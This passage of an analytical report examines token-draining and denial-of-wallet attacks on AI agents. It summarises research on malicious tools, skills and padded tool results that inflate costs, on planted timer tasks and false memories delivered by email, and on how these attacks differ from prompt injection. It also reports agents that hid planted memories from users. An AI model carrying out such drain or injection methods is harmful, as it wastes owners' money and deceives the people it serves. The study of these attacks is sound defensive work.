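Both experiments also needed a request to start the loop. Neither Shapira and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues sent an always-on agent hundreds of unrelated, harmless messages and recorded the bill, so the cost of the weekend of polite emails is still only a calculation.

### Is anyone doing this outside the laboratory?

In July 2026, the security company Bitsight warned about "token torching", its name for making an AI system burn through tokens, time and money. *Token Torching*, a post by Bitsight threat researcher Stevens, classes it as a type of denial of wallet and explains that it may not need a software vulnerability or a stolen password. The post describes methods but names no victim.

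According to IT Brew's *Meet the newest AI security threat*, the warning is based on 275 results that Stevens found on the deep and dark web, the parts of the internet that ordinary search engines don't index. In some, people claimed to have carried out such an attack, and in others they discussed how to do it or what they would use it for. Stevens saw no proof of any of the claims, and Bitsight had not seen a confirmed case.

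The number shows only that people are interested in the idea. It counts search results, so a few busy discussions could account for many of them, and it comes without a comparable count for any other attack. Bitsight sells monitoring of this kind of material and gains customers when companies worry about new threats, so it had a commercial reason to publicise any confirmed case. That makes its statement that it had none more believable.

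Bitsight's methods also differ from a flood of ordinary messages because they use specially written content, such as contradictory instructions or puzzles hidden in a document, to make the model do more processing than the task requires. An inbox owner might therefore learn little about the danger of message volume alone, even from a confirmed case of token torching.

A lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that the attacks aren't happening. As Stevens explains, each request can look normal, and the damage may first appear as a higher bill, a slower service or an exhausted limit. The owner then has to rule out a busy month, a badly written instruction and a software bug before suspecting an outsider, and still has to show that the outsider acted deliberately. Theft of access is much easier to confirm, because the owner can see calls that nobody in the organisation made. It also gives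 the thief something to use or sell, which may be why the well-documented losses involve stolen keys.

Someone who drains an agent gets no such reward. Stevens suggested to IT Brew that attackers might want to make a nuisance, limit a company's resources or distract its security staff. Staff who are investigating why tokens are disappearing have less time to notice someone stealing passwords. If attackers do use the method as a distraction, the company would probably report the theft and might never mention the tokens.

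## How can one message or tool result be made to cost as much as many?

Bitsight's warning about token torching concerned content that makes a model do more work than its task requires. This is amplification, where one message or tool result causes far more billed work than it normally would. If each of a stranger's emails costs as much to process as ten ordinary ones, 20 of them cost as much as a flood of 200, and 20 emails over a weekend are much harder to notice.

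### Three ways to raise the bill

Zhang and colleagues write the cost of a session as a sum over all its model calls:

**cost = sum of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)**

An attacker can therefore lengthen each call's input or output, or cause more calls. Output includes the reasoning that many models write before they answer, which providers bill for even if the owner never sees it.

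On Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, 10,000 extra tokens cost $0.03 as input and $0.15 as output. One extra call with a fixed context of 60,000 tokens costs $0.18, more than either. Caching discounts input but not output, so if that context is in the cache, the extra call costs only about $0.02.

The three methods also reinforce each other, because a long output becomes part of the history that every extra call processes again.

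In most of the experiments below, the attacker controls a tool or skill that the owner has already installed. Such an attacker is in a stronger position than someone who can only send an email, but installing a tool does not authorize it to spend the owner's money on useless work.

### Attacks on a single model call

The earliest of these attacks, including the energy-draining sponge examples in MITRE's catalogue, targeted one run of a model. Attacks on language models usually aim to produce a very long answer. A model stops writing when it produces a marker that ends its output. *NaturalSloth* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that most earlier attacks altered the input in ways that delayed this marker.

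One such attack is Engorgio, which Jianshuo Dong and colleagues presented in 2025. The attacker needs access to the model's internal parameters to construct the input, and the model's answer is often off topic. OverThink, by Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), needs no such access and is harder to notice. The attacker puts an unrelated problem into material that the model retrieves, such as a web page. The model works on that problem in its reasoning, then answers the user's question correctly.

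Neither attack can produce more output in one call than the software or provider allows. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sets this limit at 16,384 tokens in its experiments. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's price, that much output costs about $0.25. If a provider allows four times as much, the maximum rises to about a dollar, but the attacker still has to cause another call to exceed it.

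Zhou, Zheng and colleagues reproduced OverThink on six models, putting the decoy in the user's question because their tasks involved no retrieved documents. The results varied widely. On one set of tasks, average output rose from 389 to 13,053 tokens with GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 195 to 369 with Llama 3.3 70B.

Later work has made long outputs easier to cause. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary-looking instructions to do an impractical and pointless task can be enough. *ThinkTrap* (Li, 2026) presented an automated way to find inputs that cause long outputs without access to a model's parameters, and reported that it could bring a server's throughput close to zero. According to Zhang and colleagues, the researchers showed this slowdown on a system they hosted themselves, while their tests on commercial services showed long outputs.

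*OTora* (2026) applies the idea to agents that shop online, handle email and operate a computer. Its attack made them use up to ten times as many reasoning tokens and slowed them by about the same factor, while they completed their tasks almost as accurately. The delay may do more damage than the added cost. In the Claude baseline from OpenClaw, a request used only 343 output tokens, so even ten times as much output would raise its cost from $0.187 to about $0.23. But an agent that takes ten times as long to answer each email may never reach its owner's request.

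### A tool that prolongs the exchange

An attacker can get around the output limit by making the agent call its model again. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) misled agents into repeating actions or taking irrelevant ones, causing failure rates above 80% in several scenarios. Such failures give the agent's owner a reason to investigate. The attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* is harder to notice because the agent usually still completes the task.

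The attacker in this case runs an MCP server, the program through which an agent reaches a tool. The server offers the same functions as a legitimate one and returns the same result. But the attacker uses the server's descriptions and replies to tell the agent that the job takes several steps and that each request must contain long filler text. The server withholds the result until the last step. If the agent shortens the filler, the server returns an instruction to repeat the step.

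The model has to write the filler itself, so the owner pays for it as output. If each call can output at most M tokens and the agent makes n calls, the whole task can output at most n × M tokens. Six calls at 16,384 tokens each allow about 98,000 tokens.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues tested this on 464 requests from two collections of tool-use tasks, ToolBench and BFCL. An automated search made small changes to the server's wording and kept those that produced longer exchanges. With Qwen 3 32B on ToolBench, average output rose from 37,425 tokens with a handwritten version to 65,273 after the search.

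Across the six models, the attack produced averages of 57,255 to 90,298 output tokens per request. The table shows the highest and lowest ratios and two others.

| Model and tasks | Honest tool | Malicious tool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 tokens | 57,255 tokens | 658 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ToolBench | 260 tokens | 81,830 tokens | 315 |
| Seed 32B, BFCL | 950 tokens | 90,298 tokens | 95 |
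| Seed 32B, ToolBench | 1,298 tokens | 85,037 tokens | 66 |

Mistral Large has the highest ratio even though it produced the fewest tokens under attack. It normally answers these requests in 87 tokens, so almost any long exchange gives a high ratio. Seed 32B produced more than 1.5 times as many tokens on the same tasks, but its ratio is about a seventh as large.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues describe the 658-fold increase as a rise in cost, but they counted only output tokens and left out the context, which makes up most of an ordinary OpenClaw bill. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, 57,255 output tokens would cost about $0.86. Adding them to a normal $0.187 request would bring the total to about $1.05, or 5.6 times the normal price. The extra calls would also process more input, so the true ratio would be somewhat higher, but still far below 658.

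The claim that tasks still succeed also needs some qualification. With the benign tool, agents completed between 83.8% and 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the collection. With the malicious tool, between 76.3% and 96.2% of runs both produced the long exchange and reached the correct result. The average gap is about nine percentage points, and the largest is 19. Some of the other runs may have completed the task without the long exchange, so the gap doesn't show exactly how often the attack made tasks fail.

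When an owner runs a model on their own machines, the attack also affects other users. It raised peak use of the GPU memory for text in progress from below 1% to between 35% and 74%. Other work on the same machines slowed to about half its normal speed on average. Total energy use in the Llama tests on ToolBench rose from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours.

All these results come from an emulator built on Qwen-Agent, an open-source agent framework. Each task needed only one tool, and the tools returned fixed placeholder data instead of contacting real services. This allows a cleaner comparison between benign and malicious tools, but it removes other tools that an agent might use to escape the procedure.

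### The same attack in a working installation

Dong and colleagues put a similar procedure into a skill and installed it in OpenClaw, where the agent also had its usual tools. In the revised version of *Clawdrain*, requests using the malicious skill consumed 2.74 to 16.40 times as many input tokens as the baseline across Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash. If output grew in proportion, a request that normally costs $0.187 would cost about $0.51 at the lower ratio and $3.07 at the higher one.

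The first version reported ratios of about six to nine. It tested only Gemini 2.5 Pro and took its main figures from the session size that OpenClaw displays, while the revised version counts the input tokens of all model calls. Comparing the two sets of results therefore doesn't show that the attack became stronger.

In the first version, Dong and colleagues asked an agent with ordinary tools for the latest BBC headline, using an honest skill and then the malicious one at three settings. The session used about 28,000 tokens with the honest skill and about 125,000 with the malicious skill at its mildest setting, where the agent still returned the headline.

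At the next setting, the agent made mistakes in the filler text and the skill rejected it. On the third attempt, the agent wrote a short program to produce the filler. From then on, it used about 30 output tokens per step for filler instead of about 1,000. The session still reached 190,000 tokens, but the agent had avoided much of the output that the attack was meant to force. It could do this only because it had a command line, which the agents in the emulator lacked. Dong and colleagues also used shorter filler, which accounts for some of the difference between their ratios and those in *Beyond Max Tokens*.

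The agent failed at the most demanding setting, but that run was the most expensive. After several rejections, the agent concluded that the skill's verification system was faulty. It then tried the honest skill, searched the web, stopped stuck processes and went back to the original service. The session used about 249,000 tokens and lasted over 11 minutes, compared with under two minutes for the successful run at the previous setting. The revised version also includes a costly failure, this time with Claude.

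An evaluation that counts only successful attacks would miss these runs. An agent with many tools has more ways around an obstacle, but each attempt adds to the history and the bill. Persistence helps the agent recover from an ordinary fault, but it can also make a malicious one more expensive. It is unclear how often this happens, because the first version gives only one set of figures for each setting and doesn't report how much the results varied between runs.

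### Tool results that stay in the history

A malicious tool can also return more text than the agent needs, without targeting the model's output. If that text stays in the history, it causes the quadratic growth described earlier. Zhang and colleagues measured this with tools that padded plausible results with useless material and suggested another step.

Some of the tested tools kept the padding constant, some changed its format each time, and others began with short results and lengthened them once the task was under way. One version sent the agent from tool to tool, and another prompted it to write long answers. The main study covered 243 sessions with six model families, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. Each session began with a request of only two to ten tokens.

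Zhang and colleagues divided each session's total input by the input of its first call. The table gives this ratio for harmless tasks, the simplest attack, and the highest single run among the four variations they tested on every model family.

| Model | Harmless task, median | Simplest attack, median | Highest attack run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 5,778 | 11,116 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2 | 107 | 402 |
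| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.3 | 39.8 | 2,437 |
| Mistral Large | 23.7 | 4,337 | 14,293 |
| Nemotron 120B | 55.1 | 3,600 | 5,750 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.0 | 834 | 1,461 |

The highest figure, 14,293, measures how much input the run processed relative to its first call, not how many times more expensive the attack made the task. Harmless tasks on Mistral Large already had a median ratio of 23.7, so the record run's ratio was about 600 times that of a typical harmless one. Qwen's harmless sessions never went beyond the first call, so their ratio was 1, the lowest possible.

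The ratios are also high because the first call was so small. If it contained 100 tokens, a ratio of 14,293 would mean about 1.4 million input tokens, which would cost about $4.30 at $3 per million. If an agent with a fixed context of 60,000 tokens processed the same 1.4 million extra tokens over ten calls, they would cost the same, but its total input would be only about 34 times that of its first call. Ten calls would give a ratio of ten even without an attack.

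Zhang and colleagues could calculate a price for 69 attack sessions and nine harmless ones. The attack sessions cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most, while the harmless ones cost $0.014 on average and $0.025 at most. These are list prices without caching discounts. The relative increase is large, but a tool would have to cause this loss many times before most companies noticed it.

How quickly an attack can run up charges also limits the damage. In a separate test with GPT-OSS-120B, a cheap model, two attack sessions running at once cost $0.116 per minute, so a loss of $10 would take almost an hour and a half. At the rate measured when sessions started at intervals instead of in a burst, the same loss would take over 16 hours. These sessions stopped after two calls each, and longer ones could have run up charges faster.

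The number of calls explains much of the difference between models. Across 24 combinations of model and attack, the ratio rose with the average number of calls (correlation 0.79). All nine runs of the simplest attack on Llama 3.3 70B ended within two calls, and their ratio averaged 22.6. A version that started with short results kept the same model running longer and averaged 386. An obvious attack may therefore produce a lower ratio than a subtle one, because the agent stops sooner.

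In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran 40 sessions in which the agent completed the same procedure with exactly four model calls and four tool calls. After caching discounts, sessions with padded results cost 1.25 times as much as those with harmless results with one provider and 1.31 times as much with the other. A treatment designed to resemble a looping tool cost 0.88 and 1.00 times as much as the harmless results. So padding alone added no more than about a third to the price of these short sessions. The effect would be larger in a longer session, where the history has more time to build up.

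The results may also not hold for newer models, since GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large are older than the models that many agents now use. A newer model might recognise that a tool has stopped helping, or it might continue for longer because developers increasingly train models to persist with long tasks. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger, and the large differences among the six families make it risky to assume that one result applies to all models.

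### Leads that never run out

An attacker may not need to control a tool if the agent follows links or topics it finds in outside content. Forcepoint simulated this with a research assistant whose source returned further related topics each time the agent consulted it. According to SC Media, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10.

Forcepoint chose both the 500-call maximum and the $0.02 price per call for the demonstration, so the $10 total (500 × $0.02) doesn't measure what such an attack would cost. The simulation shows that an agent without limits can keep following new leads until something outside it stops the run. It used a simulated tool lookup, and Forcepoint told SC Media it had not seen this attack in the real world.

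A fixed price per call also leaves out the growing history. At $3 per million tokens, $0.02 pays for about 6,700 input tokens. If the first call were that size and each result added 500 tokens, 500 calls would cost about $197 without caching, or perhaps closer to a tenth of that with most of the history cached. The sizes are invented, but the example shows why the number of calls alone is a poor guide to the cost.

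Tools can also send an agent in circles. Zhang and colleagues cite Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), who reported token use up to 142 times as high when MCP tools formed cycles. Unlike an agent following an endless list of leads, an agent in a cycle returns to earlier steps, but in both cases each step can look reasonable.

### When one request fills memory or a disk

A single request can use up memory or disk space as well as tokens. Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026), tested 20 open-source agents that run as web services for this weakness and found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of them. Fifteen of the vulnerabilities now have CVE identifiers, the standard public reference numbers for software flaws.

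Their program, AgentDoS, first searches an agent's source code for operations that store data. It then uses a language model to write requests that might trigger those operations. It measures how much memory or disk space the agent uses and revises the requests that come closest to exhausting either. If the agent stops responding, the program reports a possible vulnerability. The researchers confirmed all 36 reports by hand.

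The way to exhaust a resource depends on when the software releases it:

- If it releases memory at the end of each turn, one request has to fill all of it. One agent loaded every page the model asked for into memory, even if it had loaded the same page before.
- If it keeps data until the session ends, repeated requests in that session can add up. Another agent stored the results of every database search this way.
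- If it never deletes the data, the attacker can start as many sessions as necessary. One agent limited each download to 30 seconds but kept all the files.

The last example shows that a limit on each request can work as intended and still fail, because nothing limits the total. Luo and colleagues estimated that 30 seconds allowed a file of about 300 megabytes. An agent with 10 gigabytes of free disk space would therefore run out after storing about 33 such files.

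Stored data can also grow without raising the token bill. The agent that saved database results did not send old conversations back to the model by default, so its owner did not pay for them again. But this also meant that the model's context limit did not cap the history, which could grow until it filled the machine's memory.

The tests made exhaustion easier than it would be on a large server. Luo and colleagues gave each agent only the minimum hardware it required, or 4 gigabytes of memory and 10 gigabytes of disk space if its documentation listed no minimum. Some test files were about 30 gigabytes, three times the default disk space. A bigger machine would take longer to exhaust, but the software would still not check how much space remained.

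Their attacker could also send requests directly to the agent through a web page, as a normal user would. Someone who can only email an agent has less control, since the agent may not download a file just because an email mentions one. The study shows that these faults are common in agents open to the public, but not how often an email or a poisoned web page could trigger them.

### Why the ratios cannot be ranked

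The figures from these experiments range from less than three to over 14,000, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

| Source | What it counts | Baseline | Highest ratio | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OTora* | Reasoning tokens | Agent without the attack | 10 | Shopping, email and computer-use agents |
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | Output tokens per request | Same request with an honest tool | 658 | Emulator |
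| Dong and colleagues, first version | Session size | Same request with an honest skill | About 9 | OpenClaw, one model |
| Dong and colleagues, revised version | Input tokens in all calls | Ordinary request | 16.4 | OpenClaw, three models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Input tokens in all calls | First call of the same session | 14,293 | Test program using real model services |

A single run can give very different ratios depending on what is measured. In the failed Gemini run in the first version of *Clawdrain*, the session was about nine times as large as the harmless one, but output rose 66-fold, from about 425 tokens to 28,000. That increase equals the lowest result in *Beyond Max Tokens*, even though the agent never completed the malicious procedure.

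Differences in baselines make the ratios as hard to compare as differences in measures do. A concise model gets a higher ratio than a wordy one for the same amount of wasted output. An agent with a short context gets a higher ratio than one with lengthy standing instructions, although the second agent's owner pays more for every call. An attack could therefore seem less serious on an agent that was already expensive to run.

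Price gives a rough way to compare these attacks. The most expensive session that Zhang and colleagues recorded cost $3.40, which would pay for 18 ordinary OpenClaw requests on Claude Sonnet 4.6 without caching. At the same Claude prices, an ordinary request plus the outputs in *Beyond Max Tokens* would cost as much as about six to eight ordinary requests. The revised *Clawdrain* figures correspond to roughly three to 16 requests.

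This conversion combines different models and prices and leaves out the extra input in *Beyond Max Tokens*, but it still gives a better idea of the danger than the headline ratios. In these experiments, a malicious tool or skill made one task cost about as much as several ordinary ones, or at most a couple of dozen. To match the cost of 200 ordinary requests, an attacker would need the agent to use the tool at least 11 times.

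## Why is an always-on agent more exposed than a session-bound one?

An outsider can use up an agent's resources only while the agent is running. A session-bound agent runs only in sessions that its user opens and closes, as when a programmer opens a coding assistant, has it fix a bug, reads the changes and closes it. An always-on agent runs continuously and starts turns on incoming messages or on a timer, without its owner present. The assistant that answered polite emails all weekend was always on. If its owner had instead opened a session-bound assistant on Monday morning to help with the mail, the emails would have sat in the inbox until then without using any of the agent's resources.

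The table compares typical examples of the two designs.

| | Always-on agent | Session-bound agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a turn | The owner, a timer, and anyone whose messages reach the agent | The user |
| During which hours | Day and night, unless the owner sets limits | While the session is open |
| Through how many channels | Every account and feed that the owner has connected | Mostly the material that the current task needs |
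| Is anyone watching? | Usually not | Usually |
| What persists afterwards | History, memory, files and scheduled jobs | Files, and sometimes memory |

### What can start a turn

OpenClaw's *Automations* lists many triggers besides chat messages, including scheduled jobs, watchers that wait for a condition to become true, and webhooks, including one for Gmail. In the setup that *Gmail PubSub triggers* recommends, each new email starts its own isolated run, in batches of up to 200 emails. The setup ignores the spam folder but doesn't filter senders, so any stranger whose email gets past Gmail's spam filter can start a run.

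A separate agent with almost no tools and no access to the owner's files reads this mail. That limits what a malicious email can make the agent do, but it doesn't reduce how often the agent runs.

The other common trigger is a heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at fixed intervals to check whether anything needs attention. OpenClaw's heartbeat was once a separate feature but is now, according to its *Heartbeat migration*, an ordinary scheduled job called "Proactive check" that is created during setup. It runs every 30 minutes unless the model provider's settings specify another interval. It waits until the agent is idle and then runs in the agent's main conversation. The owner can restrict it to certain hours or delete it. It does not run if its checklist is empty, but it still runs if no checklist exists.

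Owners can also schedule other jobs. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* describes jobs that run in the main session, in a fresh session each time, or in a named session that keeps its history. Some jobs run a fixed command or script without calling a model, so frequent jobs aren't necessarily expensive.

Outsiders can't make an agent's timer run more often, but they can leave content in the places the agent checks. According to OpenClaw's *Automation*, which covers the earlier heartbeat, a single turn checks the inbox, calendar and notifications together. An agent on a timer therefore takes a fixed number of turns but may find a backlog in each one, whereas an attacker can choose how many turns a message-triggered agent takes.

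### Comparing the cost of messages and timers

An ordinary request on Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $0.187 in the *Clawdrain* baseline. At that price per turn, an agent that wakes every half hour takes 48 turns a day, which cost about $9. If a stranger sends a message every ten seconds to an agent that starts a turn for each one, the agent takes 8,640 turns a day, which cost about $1,616, or 180 times as much. These figures are calculated, not measured, and ignore both the backlog and the growth of the history.

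An agent that checks for messages on a half-hourly timer costs its owner about $18 over two days, even if nobody writes. Two hundred emails over a weekend would cost the owner of a message-triggered agent about $37. The message-triggered agent is cheaper with fewer than 48 messages a day, but its cost has no upper limit when a flood arrives.

Several things could reduce the $1,616 cost. With the caching that Dong and colleagues observed, the same number of requests would cost about $415. If a stranger sent 8,640 emails a day from one address, they would probably go to the spam folder. The restricted mail reader should also have a much shorter context than a full installation, because it has few tools and no access to the owner's files.

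On chat services, OpenClaw adds messages that arrive mid-turn to the current turn. If each turn took 30 seconds, the agent could start at most 2,880 turns a day, which would cost about $539. But the added messages can cause more model calls within each turn, so counting turns would underestimate the work.

OpenClaw recommends the best available model for inboxes that receive untrusted mail, presumably because stronger models are harder to manipulate. These models usually cost more per token, so this precaution against prompt injection also makes each email in a flood more expensive to process.

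The $9 figure for timed turns can also be far too low. If the stranger keeps sending an email every ten seconds, 180 new ones arrive between half-hourly checks. At 60 tokens each, they add only 10,800 tokens, or about three cents, to each check if a tool returns them all at once, which raises the day's total to about $10.50.

If the agent instead opens the emails one by one, each email needs another model call. With a fixed context of 60,000 tokens, 180 calls cost about $32 without caching, or about $1,555 a day over 48 checks. That is almost as much as the message-triggered agent costs. Caching would reduce the daily cost to roughly $156, because the calls follow one another quickly.

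A time limit on each turn could prevent the agent from getting that far. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, which documents the older design, a half-hourly check stopped after ten minutes unless the owner set a different limit. If the agent needed ten seconds for each email, it would open 60 before the limit, which would cost about $518 a day without caching. The timer protects well if the agent reads its backlog in bulk, but much less if it handles each item separately.

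### How long the drain continues

The loss also depends on how long it takes someone to notice:

**loss = turns per hour × cost per turn × hours until someone stops the agent**

An attacker who sends one message every ten seconds, at $0.187 per turn, costs the owner about $67 an hour. If the owner is watching and stops the agent after 15 minutes, the loss is about $17. If a flood at the same rate starts at six on Friday evening and nobody looks until nine on Monday morning, the loss is about $4,241.

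Background runs give the owner little to notice. Agents in OpenClaw's isolated scheduled runs and webhook runs are told that "no one is present to clarify or approve". If the agent finds nothing worth reporting, the run ends without sending a message. By default, the older heartbeat did not deliver results to any outside chat service, but the check still ran and the owner still paid for it.

Hermes Agent, from the company Nous Research, works similarly. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, a timed turn shows no typing indicator or progress messages while it runs, and it can end silently, though approval requests and failures remain visible. This spares owners a message every half hour when nothing has happened, but it also means they can't tell from the chat whether a silent check took one model call or sixty.

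Approval requests don't help much against a resource drain, because an agent doesn't need permission to read emails and reason about them, which uses most of the resources in an email flood. In OpenClaw, a scheduled run that needs permission to execute a command waits for the owner's decision. If the owner chooses to always allow the command, later runs execute it without another request.

A user watching a session-bound agent may notice it repeating a step or drifting from the task, and can stop it after a few calls. The user loses this protection when they stop watching, for example when they leave a long coding job running overnight.

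### What the agent keeps

A stranger's messages can keep adding to the cost of an always-on agent after the stranger stops sending them. In the earlier example, 200 chat messages added $0.30 to every later model call in a shared session. If the half-hourly check runs in that session and makes one call each time, the leftover history costs another $14.40 a day. The checks are too far apart for caching to help. The extra charge continues until the owner resets the session or the software shortens its history.

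An owner can avoid this by running each check in a fresh session. According to OpenClaw's documentation for the older heartbeat, this "dramatically reduces" the tokens each check uses. But the agent then can't use the recent conversation to decide what matters, which is the reason for running the check in the existing session.

The *Clawdrain* experiments did not measure the processing that the enlarged history would add to later background checks. Dong and colleagues switched off the OpenClaw timers that trigger those checks, so their ratios cover only the requests themselves.

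Scheduled jobs can also persist, like the one an agent created during the relay in *Agents of Chaos*. OpenClaw now limits a job that an agent creates to the tools available in the turn that created it. This keeps the job from gaining more tools, but even a job with few tools uses tokens whenever it calls a model.

### Background work and prompt injection

An attacker also has more opportunities to influence an agent that runs unattended. Three studies from 2026 tested different parts of this risk, measuring changes to agents' memories and behaviour but not the cost of running them.

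*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when background checks share a session with the owner's conversation. The researchers used the January 24, 2026 version of OpenClaw and built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network whose members are mostly AI agents. The copy contained false claims about software security, finance and academic references. Agents came across these claims during their timed checks and later worked on related tasks for a user.

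False claims misled the agents at rates of up to 61% within the same session. When agents saved notes in the normal way, false claims entered long-term memory at rates of up to 91%, and their influence in later sessions reached 76%. These are the highest rates the researchers observed, so they don't describe a typical background check. Agents were most easily influenced when many other members appeared to agree with a claim.

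The posts contained false information rather than instructions, so this was not prompt injection. But a malicious instruction could reach the agent the same way, because the agent reads the content while nobody is watching and then brings it into a conversation with its owner. An owner who had asked for the information directly would be more likely to see where it came from.

The percentages apply only to the January version. A fix proposed in February would have removed uneventful checks from the session's history. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue, however, that the risk remains as long as both kinds of work share a context. The current Proactive check still runs in the main conversation by default.

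In a second study, *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, the same team (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate instructions by sending agents a single malicious email among harmless ones. The attack counted as a success only if the email made the agent save a false memory, kept it from telling its user, and affected what it did in a later session. The researchers built 108 test cases on a working email server. These can run in the foreground, where a user asks the agent to check the mail, or in the background, where a timer starts the check.

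The researchers tested the attack on 56 cases they had kept out of its training. It succeeded in 49 (87.5%) against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and in 40 (71.4%) against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacker could not see how the victim's agent responded or send a second, improved email.

The two rates come from different models and agent software, so they don't show whether background checks are easier to attack than foreground ones. The study also assumes that users don't inspect the agent's memory files or hidden tool activity. That seems realistic for most people, particularly when the agent has run for weeks and accumulated a lot of both. A session-bound agent with long-term memory could have the same weakness, so the study is stronger evidence about the danger of persistent memory than about that of running continuously.

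In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that use an agent's timer separately from attacks that use its memory. They wrote 101 attack tasks for 12 kinds of personal-assistant work and ran them on Nanobot, a small open-source agent that works much like OpenClaw. In 35 tasks, the malicious instruction had to take effect in the same turn the agent read it. In 30, it had to make the agent add a task to the list that its heartbeat timer checks. The other 36 used long-term memory and could take effect only when a user later made a related request.

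The table shows the first two groups. The last three columns are percentages of all 30 timer tasks.

| Model | Same-turn attacks that succeeded | Timer tasks planted | Ran at first wake | Ran at fifth wake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5 | 34.3% | 40.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
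| Qwen3 235B | 57.1% | 93.3% | 76.7% | 70.0% |

The risk depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.4 accepted one planted task out of 30, while Qwen3 accepted 28. Xu and colleagues write that delayed attacks generally succeed less often than immediate ones, because the agent has to accept the task first and carry it out later. That holds for GPT-5.4 and Claude, but GLM-5 and Qwen3 were more vulnerable to attacks through the timer than to attacks in the original turn.

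Agents usually carried out a task once they had accepted it. Xu and colleagues found no measurable decline in this rate over five wakes, although it fell by one or two tasks out of 30 for Gemini, GLM-5 and Qwen3. These drops could be chance, but a test this small would also miss a slow decline, and five half-hourly wakes represent only two and a half hours of normal operation. A better reason to expect the effect to last is that the planted task sits in a file that nothing in the system removes automatically.

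In one defence test, the researchers told agents on three of the models that they could inspect and edit their saved instructions and challenge suspicious entries. Over five wakes, the agents made no voluntary corrections or deletions. General warnings in the standing instructions reduced planted timer tasks from 40% to 3.3% with GLM-5 and from 10% to zero with Claude, but did not reduce them with Qwen3.

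An attacker could also use a planted task to drain an account, though none of the three studies tested this. If a single email plants a task that adds one model call with a context of 60,000 tokens to each half-hourly wake, the extra calls cost $8.64 a day without caching, or about $260 a month. With caching, they could cost less than a dollar a day, because each comes soon after another call in the same turn. The loss is small, but it continues without the attacker sending anything else.

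### Exceptions to the comparison

A session-bound design protects an agent's owner only if the user and the owner are the same person, or at least trust each other. A public chatbot on a shop's website is session-bound, since each visitor opens and closes a conversation, but the visitors are strangers and the shop pays for all of them. Someone could open a thousand conversations while everyone at the shop is asleep. The chatbot's one advantage over an always-on agent is that each new conversation can start with an empty history.

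An always-on agent can also refuse messages from strangers. OpenClaw's *IMAP email trigger* describes a plugin for ordinary mailboxes that starts a session only for messages from senders the owner has allowed. If the list of allowed senders is empty, OpenClaw disables the mailbox account. An agent that accepts only its owner's emails can therefore run continuously without a stranger's email starting a turn. Its timed checks may still read hostile content on public web pages or in feeds, but an outsider can't decide how often the checks run.

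A session-bound agent that accepts messages only from its owner can still be attacked through the web pages and tool results it reads. Most of the amplification attacks described earlier need only an ordinary task that leads the agent to a malicious tool. Such an attack can make a turn much longer, but the attacker has to wait for the user to start the turn, and the user is often there to stop it.

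An agent's exposure therefore depends on whether outsiders can trigger turns that nobody is watching. Many always-on agents allow this because they accept messages from anyone at any hour, but the shop's chatbot allows it too. The private assistant is safer than either, even though it is always on.

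## How does this threat differ from prompt injection?

Unlike prompt injection, which succeeds only if the model follows the attacker's content, flooding succeeds once the model has read it, because the provider charges the agent's owner for that input whatever the model does next.

Suppose a stranger sends the inbox agent two emails. One contains a hidden instruction to forward the owner's tax return. If the model ignores the instruction, the attack fails. The other email asks whether the owner is free on Thursday. It contains no malicious instruction to ignore, so the agent handles it as usual, which adds to the bill.

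A failed prompt injection also costs the agent's owner money, because an email the agent ignores costs almost as much as one it answers. A stranger who sends a thousand injections to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could run up a bill of nearly $187 before caching discounts, even if every injection fails.

### The two attacks compared

| | Prompt injection | Flooding |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Text that the model will follow, and an agent with something worth misusing | An address that the agent reads, and many messages or large ones |
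| What it harms | Secrecy and integrity | Money and availability |
| How harm grows with volume | More attempts raise the chance of success, but one success may be enough | Each message adds to the loss |
| What limits the worst case | The agent's permissions | The owner's budget or quota |
| What can reveal it | A suspicious instruction, or an action that the owner didn't request | An unusual number of messages, or the bill |
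| Whether a better model helps | Often | Very little, and it may cost more |

Integrity here means nobody changes the owner's data or directs the agent's actions without permission. Availability means the agent works when its owner needs it.

A single prompt injection can do more damage than a single polite email meant to exhaust an agent's resources. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses eleven real attacks on agents. In one, a single document or website could plant an instruction in the memory feature of ChatGPT's Mac app that made the app send all of the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

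Limiting the damage from one attack also doesn't limit the damage from the other. An agent that can read only public documents has few secrets to leak, but a resource-exhaustion attack can still empty its account. A budget of two dollars a day prevents a large bill, but leaking a password may take only a few cents of that budget.

Flooding an agent with email requires less knowledge of the target than prompt injection does. The attacker in *Breaking Agents* doesn't know which model or software the agent uses, but does know some of its functions, such as sending email. Someone sending a flood needs only the agent's email address, though getting hundreds of messages past a spam filter may take some effort.

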